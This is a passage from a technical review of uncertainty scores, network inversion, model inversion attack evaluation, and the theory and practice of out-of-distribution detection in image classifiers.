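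On real MNIST digits, they compared HMC with methods that need less compute. A single dropout network had holes, regions where it was confident but HMC was uncertain. An ensemble of dropout networks removed many of these holes, but not all. An ensemble of ordinary networks had more holes than the dropout ensemble. This last result matters most here because Autoinverse and Schut and colleagues both use ensembles of ordinary networks. Schut and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that deep ensembles are more uncertain about less probable images, but the strong correlation it reports is for HMC.

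Even a careful Bayesian approximation can assign low uncertainty to inputs far from the training data. Antorán and colleagues used a variant of HMC to train their network on a toy dataset of two crescents in a plane. The network's epistemic uncertainty grew above and below the data but not to the sides, so a search could move far sideways without any penalty.

A limited search found no later study that maps the holes of deep ensembles in the same way. The best related evidence is the printer experiment in *Autoinverse*, where the predictions of ten ReLU networks sometimes agreed in a region without data, and varying the activation functions prevented this. So ensembles seem to make holes smaller and rarer, and ensembles with varied activation functions probably do so more reliably, but nobody has shown that ensembles remove the holes.

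### The more candidates, the luckier the winner

A search can mislead even if the score is not badly wrong anywhere. Every score has some error, and choosing the candidate with the best score favours those whose errors happen to improve their scores.

Suppose all candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. On average, the best-scoring of 10 candidates looks better than it is by about 1.5s, rising to 2.5s for 100 candidates and 3.2s for 1,000. If every design would miss its target by 5 mm and s is 1 mm, the best-scoring of 1,000 appears to miss by only about 1.8 mm. The engineer gains nothing from the search and overestimates how well the design will work.

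Usually some candidates really are better than others, so the search does help. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 will score about 4.6s better than the average one. Half of that margin is real and half is luck. Choosing by score still makes sense in this case, but the winning score overstates how good the candidate is.

A score can be quite accurate for any two candidates and still fail when there are many. Harikumar and Rana give the chance that errors of this kind reverse the order of two items as

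1 − Φ(Δ / (√2 s)),

where Δ is the true difference and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a difference of 3s, the chance is only 1.7%. But if one good candidate competes with 1,000 that are each worse by 3s, at least one of them will look better than it more than half the time.

Holes make this worse because their errors are far larger than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 lies in a hole and gets a perfect score. A search that draws 10 candidates at random has a 1% chance of including such a candidate, and a search that draws 1,000 has a 63% chance. Either search will choose a false candidate if it draws one. Gradient search follows the score downhill, so it can reach holes that random sampling would almost never hit. But its successive steps are close together and share most of their errors, so 1,000 steps are not equivalent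 to 1,000 independent candidates.

### Keeping the search honest

CLUE addresses this by searching only among the outputs of a generative model. The comparison with the gradient step suggests that this works well, particularly for images, where changing the input in most directions produces noise. Besides the need to train the generative model, the method has two drawbacks. First, a weak generative model smooths away the unusual features that made the network uncertain. Antorán and colleagues found that just encoding and decoding an uncertain digit with a small VAE lowered its entropy considerably, so the explanation showed what the VAE couldn't reproduce instead of what made the classifier uncertain. Second, a generative model trained on existing designs would make it harder for an engineer to find a new kind of design.

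A decoder doesn't exclude holes either. Smith and Gal found holes in a VAE's outputs by decoding codes far from those of real digits. CLUE is less likely to reach such holes because it starts at the code of a real image and penalizes every change. δ-CLUE further reduces the risk by limiting the distance between codes. A search that starts from random codes has neither the penalty nor the limit.

A more varied ensemble lets the search explore freely, but every member adds computation to training and to each search step. Schut and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first ten members, at least for networks of one design on MNIST. Drawing weights by MCMC may cover more possibilities, but Antorán and colleagues needed 625 passes through the MNIST data to collect their 300 sets of weights. Neither approach removes errors that all the networks share.

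The third remedy is to check the result with a model that the search never used. Antorán and colleagues used this check in their evaluation. They trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the true data source, and drew artificial data from it. The Bayesian network and CLUE's own VAE were trained only on this artificial data. When CLUE or another method altered an input, the first generative model could calculate how ambiguous the altered input really was. An alteration that only exploited a weakness of the Bayesian network would not change this calculation.

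On MNIST, Antorán and colleagues combined the remaining uncertainty and the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1. CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, while the gradient step scored 0.66 and 0.68. The gradient step had lowered the network's own entropy on real digits nearly as much as CLUE had, so the gap was clear only in the separate check. That check isn't fully independent, because the model that served as the true source was also a kind of VAE, which might favour CLUE. They argue that such models are flexible enough to keep this advantage small. CLUE also stayed closer to the real training images.

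Checking with a second model takes little compute because it only has to evaluate the final candidates. How much the check helps depends on whether the two models' errors are related. If they are unrelated, the candidate that scored best out of 1,000 gets no undeserved advantage in the second score. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, about half of the original 3.2s advantage remains. A simulator or a model trained on different data is therefore a much stronger check than another network trained on the same data.

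A check also loses its value if the engineer keeps searching until a candidate passes it. Suppose the second model scores 100 equally good finalists and the engineer keeps the one with the best score. That score is too good by about 2.5 times the second model's standard deviation, because the second model has become part of the search. The engineer can still use the score to choose a design, but an unbiased estimate of how well that design works has to come from a fresh test, ideally on the true process.

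## Do recognisable reconstructions show that a model can be trusted?

A simple way to check an inverted image is to look at it. If the inverted images that a digit classifier labels as sevens look like sevens, the classifier seems to have learned what a seven is.

Suhail and colleagues treat increasingly recognisable inverted images as visual evidence that a classifier's decision boundaries become sharper and more stable during TIE, a training loop that moves uncertain inverted images into a garbage class. In their examples for MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the inverted images from early epochs look like noise, and later ones look more and more like their classes. Their MNIST plots also show that, on the inverted images, entropy and UE (TIE's softmax-based uncertainty score) fall during training, while confidence and the top class's lead over the others rise.

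The curves add little evidence that the model can be trusted, because the generator's loss rewards images that the classifier labels confidently. Any generator that is learning its task should produce such curves, whatever its images look like. Counterfeits also receive near-perfect confidence, although they look nothing like digits.

The images are better evidence, but they don't distinguish good uncertainty scores from bad ones. Suhail and colleagues describe the late images as recognisable for all four datasets, yet UE misses far more unfamiliar images for the CIFAR-10 classifier than for the MNIST one. The paper also shows no inversions of its much weaker noise-only baseline. If those inversions looked as good, recognisability would have little to do with how well a model rejects unfamiliar images.

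### Robust classifiers

The best support for the claim comes from classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. For each training image, adversarial training finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with and without this method. They then inverted each network's representation R(x), which consists of the activations just before the final classification layer. Starting from one photograph x₁, they searched for the change δ that minimises

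‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where x₂ is a different photograph. With an ordinary network, the search nearly matched the representation of x₂ while the image often still looked like x₁. With a robust network, the result looked like x₂ whatever the starting image. Engstrom and colleagues used no generator and no smoothness penalty, so the resemblance must have come from the network.

A made-up example shows why robustness could have this effect. Suppose an activation equals a + 10b, where a is the strength of a visible stroke and b is the strength of a pattern too faint to notice. The smallest change that raises the activation by 10 adds 0.99 to b and only 0.1 to a, so the image looks the same. If robust training cuts the weight of b from 10 to 0.1, the smallest change adds 9.9 to a, so the stroke appears in the image.

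Robust inversion also worked on photographs from classes missing from the training data and on structured random patterns, so the representation retains a lot of information about images in general. But a classifier can retain the details of an unfamiliar photograph and still give it one of the known labels, so these reconstructions don't show that it can detect unfamiliar images.

A later paper, *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020), also describes robust representations as almost invertible, but warns that robust features are not always good ones. In CIFAR-10, for example, green is highly correlated with frogs. A classifier that relied mainly on green might still yield a convincing frog when inverted, yet label a leaf as a frog.

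### What the generator contributes

TIE's images come from a generator, which can itself add realism. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024) shows how much the result depends on the generator's loss. Suhail and Sethi trained ordinary convolutional classifiers on the same four datasets. With the basic inversion loss, the generated images were "unlike anything the model was trained on". After they changed the loss and gave the generator one-hot vectors instead of soft ones, the images resembled the training data.

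Two of the new terms don't use the classifier. One penalises pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. The other adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes static directly. The penalty is 3 for a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, but only 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1. Other terms do use the classifier, and reward images that keep their label after a small change and images for which the loss has a small gradient with respect to the weights, as it should for training images. Suhail and Sethi don't test the terms separately, so their results don't show how much of the realism comes from the classifier.

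Their comparison gives TIE some support. TIE's loss has no smoothness or gradient term and closely resembles the basic loss that produced random-looking images from ordinary classifiers. If the images from late in TIE's training are recognisable anyway, its training loop has probably changed the classifier. The garbage class may work a little like the discriminator in a GAN. Once the classifier learns to reject one kind of noise, the generator has to produce something else to get a real label. Recognisable images would then show that the classifier rejects the kinds of images its generator used to make, but not that its boundaries are clean everywhere.

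Suhail and Sethi reconstructed images from classifiers trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images of digits or clothes, and image quality generally fell as the training set grew. More training data usually makes a classifier more reliable, so the best-looking reconstructions probably came from the least reliable classifiers, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Suhail and Sethi judged quality by eye and did not report these classifiers' accuracy. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) mentions the same pattern in earlier work, where more of the training samples could be recovered, and in better quality, when a network was trained on fewer of them.

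### Many images, one output

Even without a generator, the search method influences whether the result is recognisable. The directions in which an image can change without affecting a linear layer's outputs, at least 774 of them for a 784-pixel image and ten scores, make up the layer's null space. If W is the layer's weight matrix and v is a pattern in the null space, then Wv = 0, so

W(x + v) = Wx.

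A clear seven and the same seven obscured by such a pattern therefore get identical scores. If this layer is the first in a deeper network, the later layers cannot distinguish the two images either, because they receive the same numbers for both.

Pattichis and colleagues use null spaces to sample inputs. They begin with the desired class probabilities and undo the softmax, taking log yᵢ minus the average of all the log yⱼ as the logit of class i. Then, from the last layer to the first, they undo the activation function, subtract the bias and apply the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest input that produces the required values or comes close to them. At each layer they add a random vector from the null space. Finally, they run the image through the network to check the output.

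This does not generate every possible image with the requested output, although they say it does. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but their formula only chooses logits that average zero. Their algorithm also doesn't keep pixel values in the valid range, so some of its results may not be valid images.

An earlier method by two members of the group started its search from training images, and its images for a one-layer network looked much like real digits. The new method's images for such a network look much less like digits. Recognisability can therefore depend on where the search starts and what it adds along the way, as well as on the network. The images for the deeper networks look like noise, but this isn't a sign of poor accuracy, since the networks with two and six layers correctly classified 95.4% and 96.9% of validation digits.

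### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

Feature visualisation is closely related to inversion. It searches for an image that maximises the activation of one unit in a network, such as the output for a class, and researchers use the image to explain what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that the image can be unrelated to how the unit responds to natural images.

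They built a "fooling circuit" around an output unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when visualised. The circuit uses an existing donut unit D, an existing feather unit F and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images from the visualisation process. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

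For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0 and A equals D, so the optimiser produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the whole output layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. The model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

With a second method, they made all 512 visualisations in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy. They added units that stay inactive on natural images and respond only to the much higher activations that visualisation produces.

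Most networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualised each class and measured how closely the activations in every layer matched those for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore produced the right output for the visualisations while processing them differently from photographs in most of its layers.

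Theorems by Geirhos and colleagues explain why a unit's extremes reveal so little about its other activations. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows only its highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even those trained to fit their data. They also prove that no rule can reliably predict whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum, because another network could have the same two extremes and respond differently to other images.

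The theorems have a partial exception for functions known to change slowly as their input changes. This fits the results for robust classifiers, since adversarial training discourages sudden changes, though it doesn't provide a known limit on how fast the output can change across all inputs. The theorems also concern worst cases, so visualisations may still be informative for many real networks. A varied set of inverted images reveals more than a single maximum. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

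### Faces of the wrong people

Privacy researchers have directly tested whether realistic reconstructions are accurate. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a face classifier to try to reconstruct the face of someone in its training data. Recent attacks search the codes of a GAN trained on other faces for an image that the classifier labels as the target person. The GAN makes the result look like a face, but it may not be the target's face.

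Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same people, also identifies the reconstruction as the target. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) explains that a reconstruction can be a meaningless pattern that only the attacked network classifies as the target, so a different network should be used to check it. But two networks trained on the same task and data can make the same mistakes. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 attack set-ups, most of them on faces. It used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs.

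| Attack and classifier | GAN's training images | Second classifier accepts | Gemini accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGMI, ResNet-18 | Portrait photographs (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI, ResNet-18 | Faces in artworks (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | Portrait photographs (FFHQ) | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The first two rows use the same attack and type of classifier, and differ only in the GAN's training images. Gemini's acceptance rate depended heavily on those images, falling from 34.5% with photographs to 1.6% with artworks. The second classifier still accepted nearly three quarters of the reconstructions from the GAN trained on artworks.

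For one of the attacks, the second classifier named the target for 89% of the reconstructions that did not show the target. As a control, Ho and colleagues assigned randomly chosen target names to ordinary photographs of strangers, and the classifier's prediction matched the assigned name only 0.9% of the time. The false reconstructions therefore probably contain patterns that both classifiers respond to but people don't recognise as the target.

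The headline false-positive rate of up to 99% comes from the worst set-up and relies on Gemini's judgements. Against human judgements, the second classifier accepted 43.7% of the failed reconstructions, and Gemini accepted 15.1%. In another comparison, on 215 images where at least three of four people agreed, Gemini accepted 22.9% of those that people had rejected. So classifiers do accept failed reconstructions, but may do so less often than the headline figure suggests.

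### Matching the training images

A reconstruction that matched a real training image would at least show that the network contained information about that image, but this would be evidence of memorisation more than of clean boundaries. Suhail and Sethi report no such measured match.

Haim and co-authors proposed a way to recover training images from a network's weights in 2022. For certain ReLU networks trained long enough to separate two classes, the weights θ, suitably scaled, approach

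θ = Σ λᵢ ∇θ[yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ)], with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where Φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The method searches for images and multipliers λᵢ that satisfy this equation.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that many other sets of images can satisfy the equation equally well. In a two-layer network, if x + v and x − v switch on the same ReLUs as x, the gradient at x is the average of the gradients at x + v and x − v. This pair can therefore replace a real image x, each with half its multiplier. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, for example, v can change that pixel by any amount, so the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

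Refael and colleagues tested this on a network trained on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin. They started the search at different distances from the origin. The final objective was between 330 and 332 every time, but the recovered points were farther from the real data when the search started at the wrong distance. They also shifted every pixel value in CIFAR training images by a constant that the search did not account for. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions looked like blends of several training images, and with a shift of 5, the reconstruction failed completely. Successful reconstruction therefore depended largely on knowing the valid pixel range.

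*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about recovering the true data, but it assumes that all training examples lie on a sphere of known radius, which is also prior knowledge about the data.

### Evidence that would support the claim

Recognisability is evidence of reliability only if it predicts how well a classifier works on data unlike its training set. Researchers could test this by training a few hundred classifiers with different architectures, datasets and training methods, and inverting them all with the same generator and loss. People who didn't know the intended labels would then name what each image showed. If recognisability predicts reliability, then among classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary test images, those with more recognisable inversions should be more accurate on shifted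 data, such as blurred photographs or pictures from a different camera.

None of these papers runs such a test. Ho and colleagues come closest, comparing five versions of a face classifier, four of them defended against model inversion. The undefended version was 94.9% accurate, and Gemini recognised the target in 28.7% of its reconstructions. A version with some skip connections removed was almost as accurate, at 94.2%, but Gemini recognised the target in only 18.4% of its reconstructions. Developers can therefore make reconstructions much less recognisable with little loss of accuracy. Five versions are too few to establish a correlation, and Ho and colleagues did not test them on shifted data.

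## What can an uncertainty score say about data the model has not seen?

Every detector of unfamiliar inputs divides all possible inputs into a region it accepts and a region it rejects. Suppose the user sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. FPR@95%TPR is then the probability that an input from a new source falls in the accepted region. Training determines this region but does not affect which inputs the new source produces, so the rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

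For example, suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector accepts readings between −1.96 and 1.96.

| New source | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 0.1% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 83% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 100% |

The detector accepts the third source more often than it accepts normal readings.

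Restricting the accepted region A to normal inputs would solve the problem, but nobody knows where to draw the boundary. A detector that accepted only its training images would reject every new normal image. To accept 95% of new normal images, it has to accept many images outside its training set, and the training data alone don't determine how far the region should extend. This applies to softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement and a garbage class. TIE's high rejection rates, for example, show that few images from five particular datasets fall in its accepted region.

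Uncertainty scores for current classifiers still accept many unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for such images in ImageNet's validation set, where the original annotators had given some images the wrong label. One image labelled as an electric ray shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. An earlier check could not assign 2,597 images to any of the 1,000 classes, and human annotators confirmed that 655 of these belong to none of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 scores on eight ImageNet classifiers. Even with the best score for each classifier, the FPR@95%TPR was between 64.4% and 80.2%. They also tested models that match images with text, and the rate was at least 51% for every combination of model and score.

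These images are hard because they were found among those people had already mistaken for members of a known class, and more than half are close relatives of that class. The figures therefore don't estimate how many ordinary unfamiliar images would pass.

### Impossibility results

A detector can fail to recognize unfamiliar data even if it knows the distribution of normal inputs exactly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for every score, there is some source of new data that the score distinguishes from normal inputs no better than chance. They assume that different inputs can share a score, which is hard to avoid when the score reduces a whole image to one number.

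A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose there are four normal inputs, a, b, c and d, all equally common. The score is 1 for a and b, and 2 for c and d. A new source produces only a and c, equally often. Half its inputs score 1 and half score 2, exactly like the normal inputs, so no threshold on the score separates the new source from the normal one.

In this example, however, every input from the new source is also a normal input, and only the frequencies have changed, so a single a or c isn't unfamiliar. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every possible source, but a CIFAR-10 classifier may still be able to detect images of house numbers.

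Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath distinguish two cases using the support of a distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce. No detector is perfect if the supports of the normal and new distributions overlap, but if they don't, a perfect model of the normal distribution detects every input from the new one because it gives each a probability of zero. They consider non-overlapping supports more realistic for image datasets, since nobody expects to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, however many samples they take. They attribute failures on such pairs to errors in the model, which leaves open whether a model could learn the support from a finite sample.

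Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this with learning theory, and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a collection of situations, each of which pairs a distribution of normal inputs with a source of unfamiliar ones. A training method A receives n labelled normal examples S and no unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for the collection if some method satisfies

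E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where R is the expected loss, inf R(h) is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier can reach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every situation.

If the collection contains all situations, including overlapping ones, detection isn't learnable with any family of classifiers that has a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Excluding overlap doesn't suffice either. Detection remains unlearnable if the family has a finite VC dimension, if for every input some classifier in the family rejects it, and if the classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is normally finite for networks of a fixed size.)

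For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a 28 by 28 image with 256 grey levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. But the guarantee holds as the amount of data grows, and with so many possible images, it could require far more data than anyone can collect.

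A more practical result applies when inputs are bounded and the number of possible normal distributions is limited. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss on both the normal data and every unfamiliar source in the collection. Adding one more source can break this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detection algorithm that works everywhere.

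### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required amount of data depend on the distribution. They prove that even then, a lack of overlap between normal and OOD data isn't enough to guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many situations that differ in which of the remaining inputs are normal. Further assumptions can make detection learnable.

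| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the amount of data may vary | Learnable with one amount of data for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between normal and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited diameter |
| A density that changes smoothly, for either kind of input | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited diameter |
| A convex normal region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
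| A convex normal region and a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

For the second row, the detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ away from normal ones, it never accepts an unfamiliar input. It rejects fewer normal inputs as the training examples fill the normal region.

Filling the region can take a lot of data. Suppose normal inputs fill a cube with sides of length 10, and τ is 1. Divide the cube into cells whose opposite corners are at most 1 apart, so that one example in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell. The cube then needs 10 cells in one dimension, 225 in two and about 10¹⁵ in ten. Real images occupy a much smaller part of their space, which may be why practical detectors do as well as they do. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that real datasets have favourable properties.

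The method also has to know τ, and normal data contain no information about how close the next unfamiliar source will come.

### The critique by Li and colleagues

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Scores based on features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and scores based on class probabilities measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

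One experiment showed how features can fail. A network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

Class probabilities can show low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one correct label, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues used class probabilities to separate these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Conversely, confidence was as high on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, scores based on class probabilities had an average FPR@95%TPR of over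 60%.

Li and colleagues also measured how much detection could improve if the developer knew the unfamiliar data in advance. Keeping only the features that best separate familiar from unfamiliar images improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't select them without knowing which unfamiliar data the model will receive.

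Their test of an extra class is directly relevant to garbage classes. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that the extra class works only if the training outliers resemble the ones that arrive later. Their experiment doesn't address inverted images, which resemble nothing in particular, so whether the extra class would work for them is an open question.

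They also argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. As a Bayesian model sees more familiar data, it becomes more certain about its weights and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew.

Even a good model of the normal data doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs when the two distributions overlap. In one of the paper's examples, normal inputs have mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their true density under the distribution of normal inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by a badly wrong model centred far to the left, which amounts to rejecting large values, gives 0.92. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar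 inputs in this example happen to be mostly larger than the normal ones.

### How far the critique reaches

The experiments don't fully support parts of the critique. Li and colleagues call some of the error irreducible because even an "oracle", a classifier trained on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, can't separate them completely. But their oracle is linear, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features surround unfamiliar ones, only a curved boundary could separate them. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of what the features lack, not a strict lower limit on every detector's error.

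The experiment on epistemic uncertainty is similarly limited because it used only a linear layer trained on fixed features. With enough data, the weights of such a layer are almost completely determined. The weights of a deep network are much less constrained by data, so ensemble disagreement far from the data may not vanish as the training set grows.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The low score came from a flaw in the test, which used memos as the "unfamiliar" class even though the model had been trained on them and the detector's set of normal examples still contained them. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC for the same class was 0.911. Some apparent detection failures are therefore mistakes in the benchmark, which researchers can fix.

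But Balachandran also found the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on normal data matched it. The network contained the information, but the detectors failed to identify which part of it to use. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, so this agreement is useful but not yet strong confirmation.

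The disagreement between Li's group and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath is partly about which cases matter. If supports never overlap, a perfect density model would work, and research should aim at better models. Fi-ImageNet-1k shows why overlap is hard to dismiss. Its images were collected the same way as the rest of ImageNet, so statistically they belong to the same distribution. They are unfamiliar only in that none of the 1,000 labels is right.

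### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Avoiding wrong answers doesn't necessarily require rejecting unfamiliar inputs. A digit classifier may correctly label a 7 in a typeface that was absent from its training data, yet mislabel a smudged 7 from its test set. Rejecting the first input and accepting the second would discard a correct answer and keep a wrong one.

In a language experiment, Li and colleagues used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. More than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a second dataset, passed as familiar, which they count as failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may well have been right about many of them. The experiment measures how many examples were accepted but doesn't show how many of those the model got wrong.

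Unfamiliarity and error are still related. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier's errors tend to occur where the generative model assigns low probability. A score based on this probability can help find mistakes on both ordinary test images and unfamiliar ones, but it can't find a confident mistake whose features look typical, like the dog that the network takes for a cat.

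A model's accuracy and its ability to detect new classes don't always improve together. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about images from unrelated classes, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than ten percent. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and finds that reaching a basic level of accuracy generally helps detection, while more elaborate training that raises accuracy further can make detection worse. The combination of model and score alone accounts for over 20% of the variation in detection performance, so a score that works well for one network may work badly for another.

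### When the data shift

A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated on new data even when every class is familiar, because calibration depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to both clear and blurred photographs, but correctly labels 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the blurred ones. If three quarters are clear, it is right 80% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5), so it is perfectly calibrated. If a new camera produces only blurred photographs, its confidence is still 80% but it is right only half the time, even though neither the classifier nor the correct label for any photograph has changed.

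In 2019, Ovadia and co-authors compared uncertainty methods on image, text and online advertising data. In some tests they made the data gradually less like the training data, for example by rotating digits or corrupting photographs. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably mean good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary data but worse than other methods as the shift grew. Deep ensembles did best on most tasks, and about five members gave most of the benefit, but their calibration also worsened under shift.

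A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give users no way to choose which answers to reject. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its correct ones. Rabanser therefore treats the ranking of answers as a separate source of error in abstention. Adjusting all confidences by a fixed rule that preserves their order can correct the stated percentages, but the model will still abstain on the same answers when it has to reject a given share.

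### Guarantees far from the data

Some guarantees cover unseen data, including inputs very far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax confidence of an ordinary ReLU network tends to 1 on such distant inputs. In 2020, Kristiadi and co-authors showed that replacing the fixed weights of a two-class network with a Gaussian distribution over weights prevents this, and that doing so for only the last layer is enough.

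Far along a straight line from the origin, the average logit gap grows in proportion to the distance d. So does its standard deviation, because uncertain weights multiply ever larger inputs. If the average is m·d and the standard deviation is s·d, a common approximation gives a confidence of

σ(m·d / √(1 + π·s²·d²/8)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). As d grows, the 1 under the root becomes irrelevant, d cancels, and the confidence approaches σ(m / (s·√(π/8))). With m = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it is 62% at distance 1, 82% at distance 10 and 83% at distance 100. The two-class model in the earlier example, which had the same m but fixed weights, reached 99.3% at distance 10.

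The limit on confidence depends on s, the uncertainty in the weights. If s is 0.1, the confidence can rise to 99.97%, which is too close to 100% to serve as a warning. More training data usually make s smaller, which weakens the guarantee, as Li and colleagues' argument about epistemic uncertainty would suggest.

Meinke and Hein, also in 2020, obtained a stronger guarantee by adding explicit densities. One density, p_in, is concentrated around the training data, and the other, p_out, is spread more widely. With equal weight on both, the probability of class y among K classes is

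[p_in(x)·p(y | x, in) + p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)].

Near the data, p_in can dominate, which keeps the combined prediction close to the classifier's, but p_out dominates far away and moves the probability of every class toward 1/K. For example, suppose both densities are one-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean, with a standard deviation of 1 for p_in and 3 for p_out, and a two-class classifier is completely certain everywhere. The combined confidence is then 83% at distance 1 from the mean, 67% at distance 2 and 53% at distance 3.

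Because the densities depend only on distance, Meinke and Hein can also compute an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball around a given point. If the bound is low, the model assigns low confidence to every input in the ball. Testing could not establish this.

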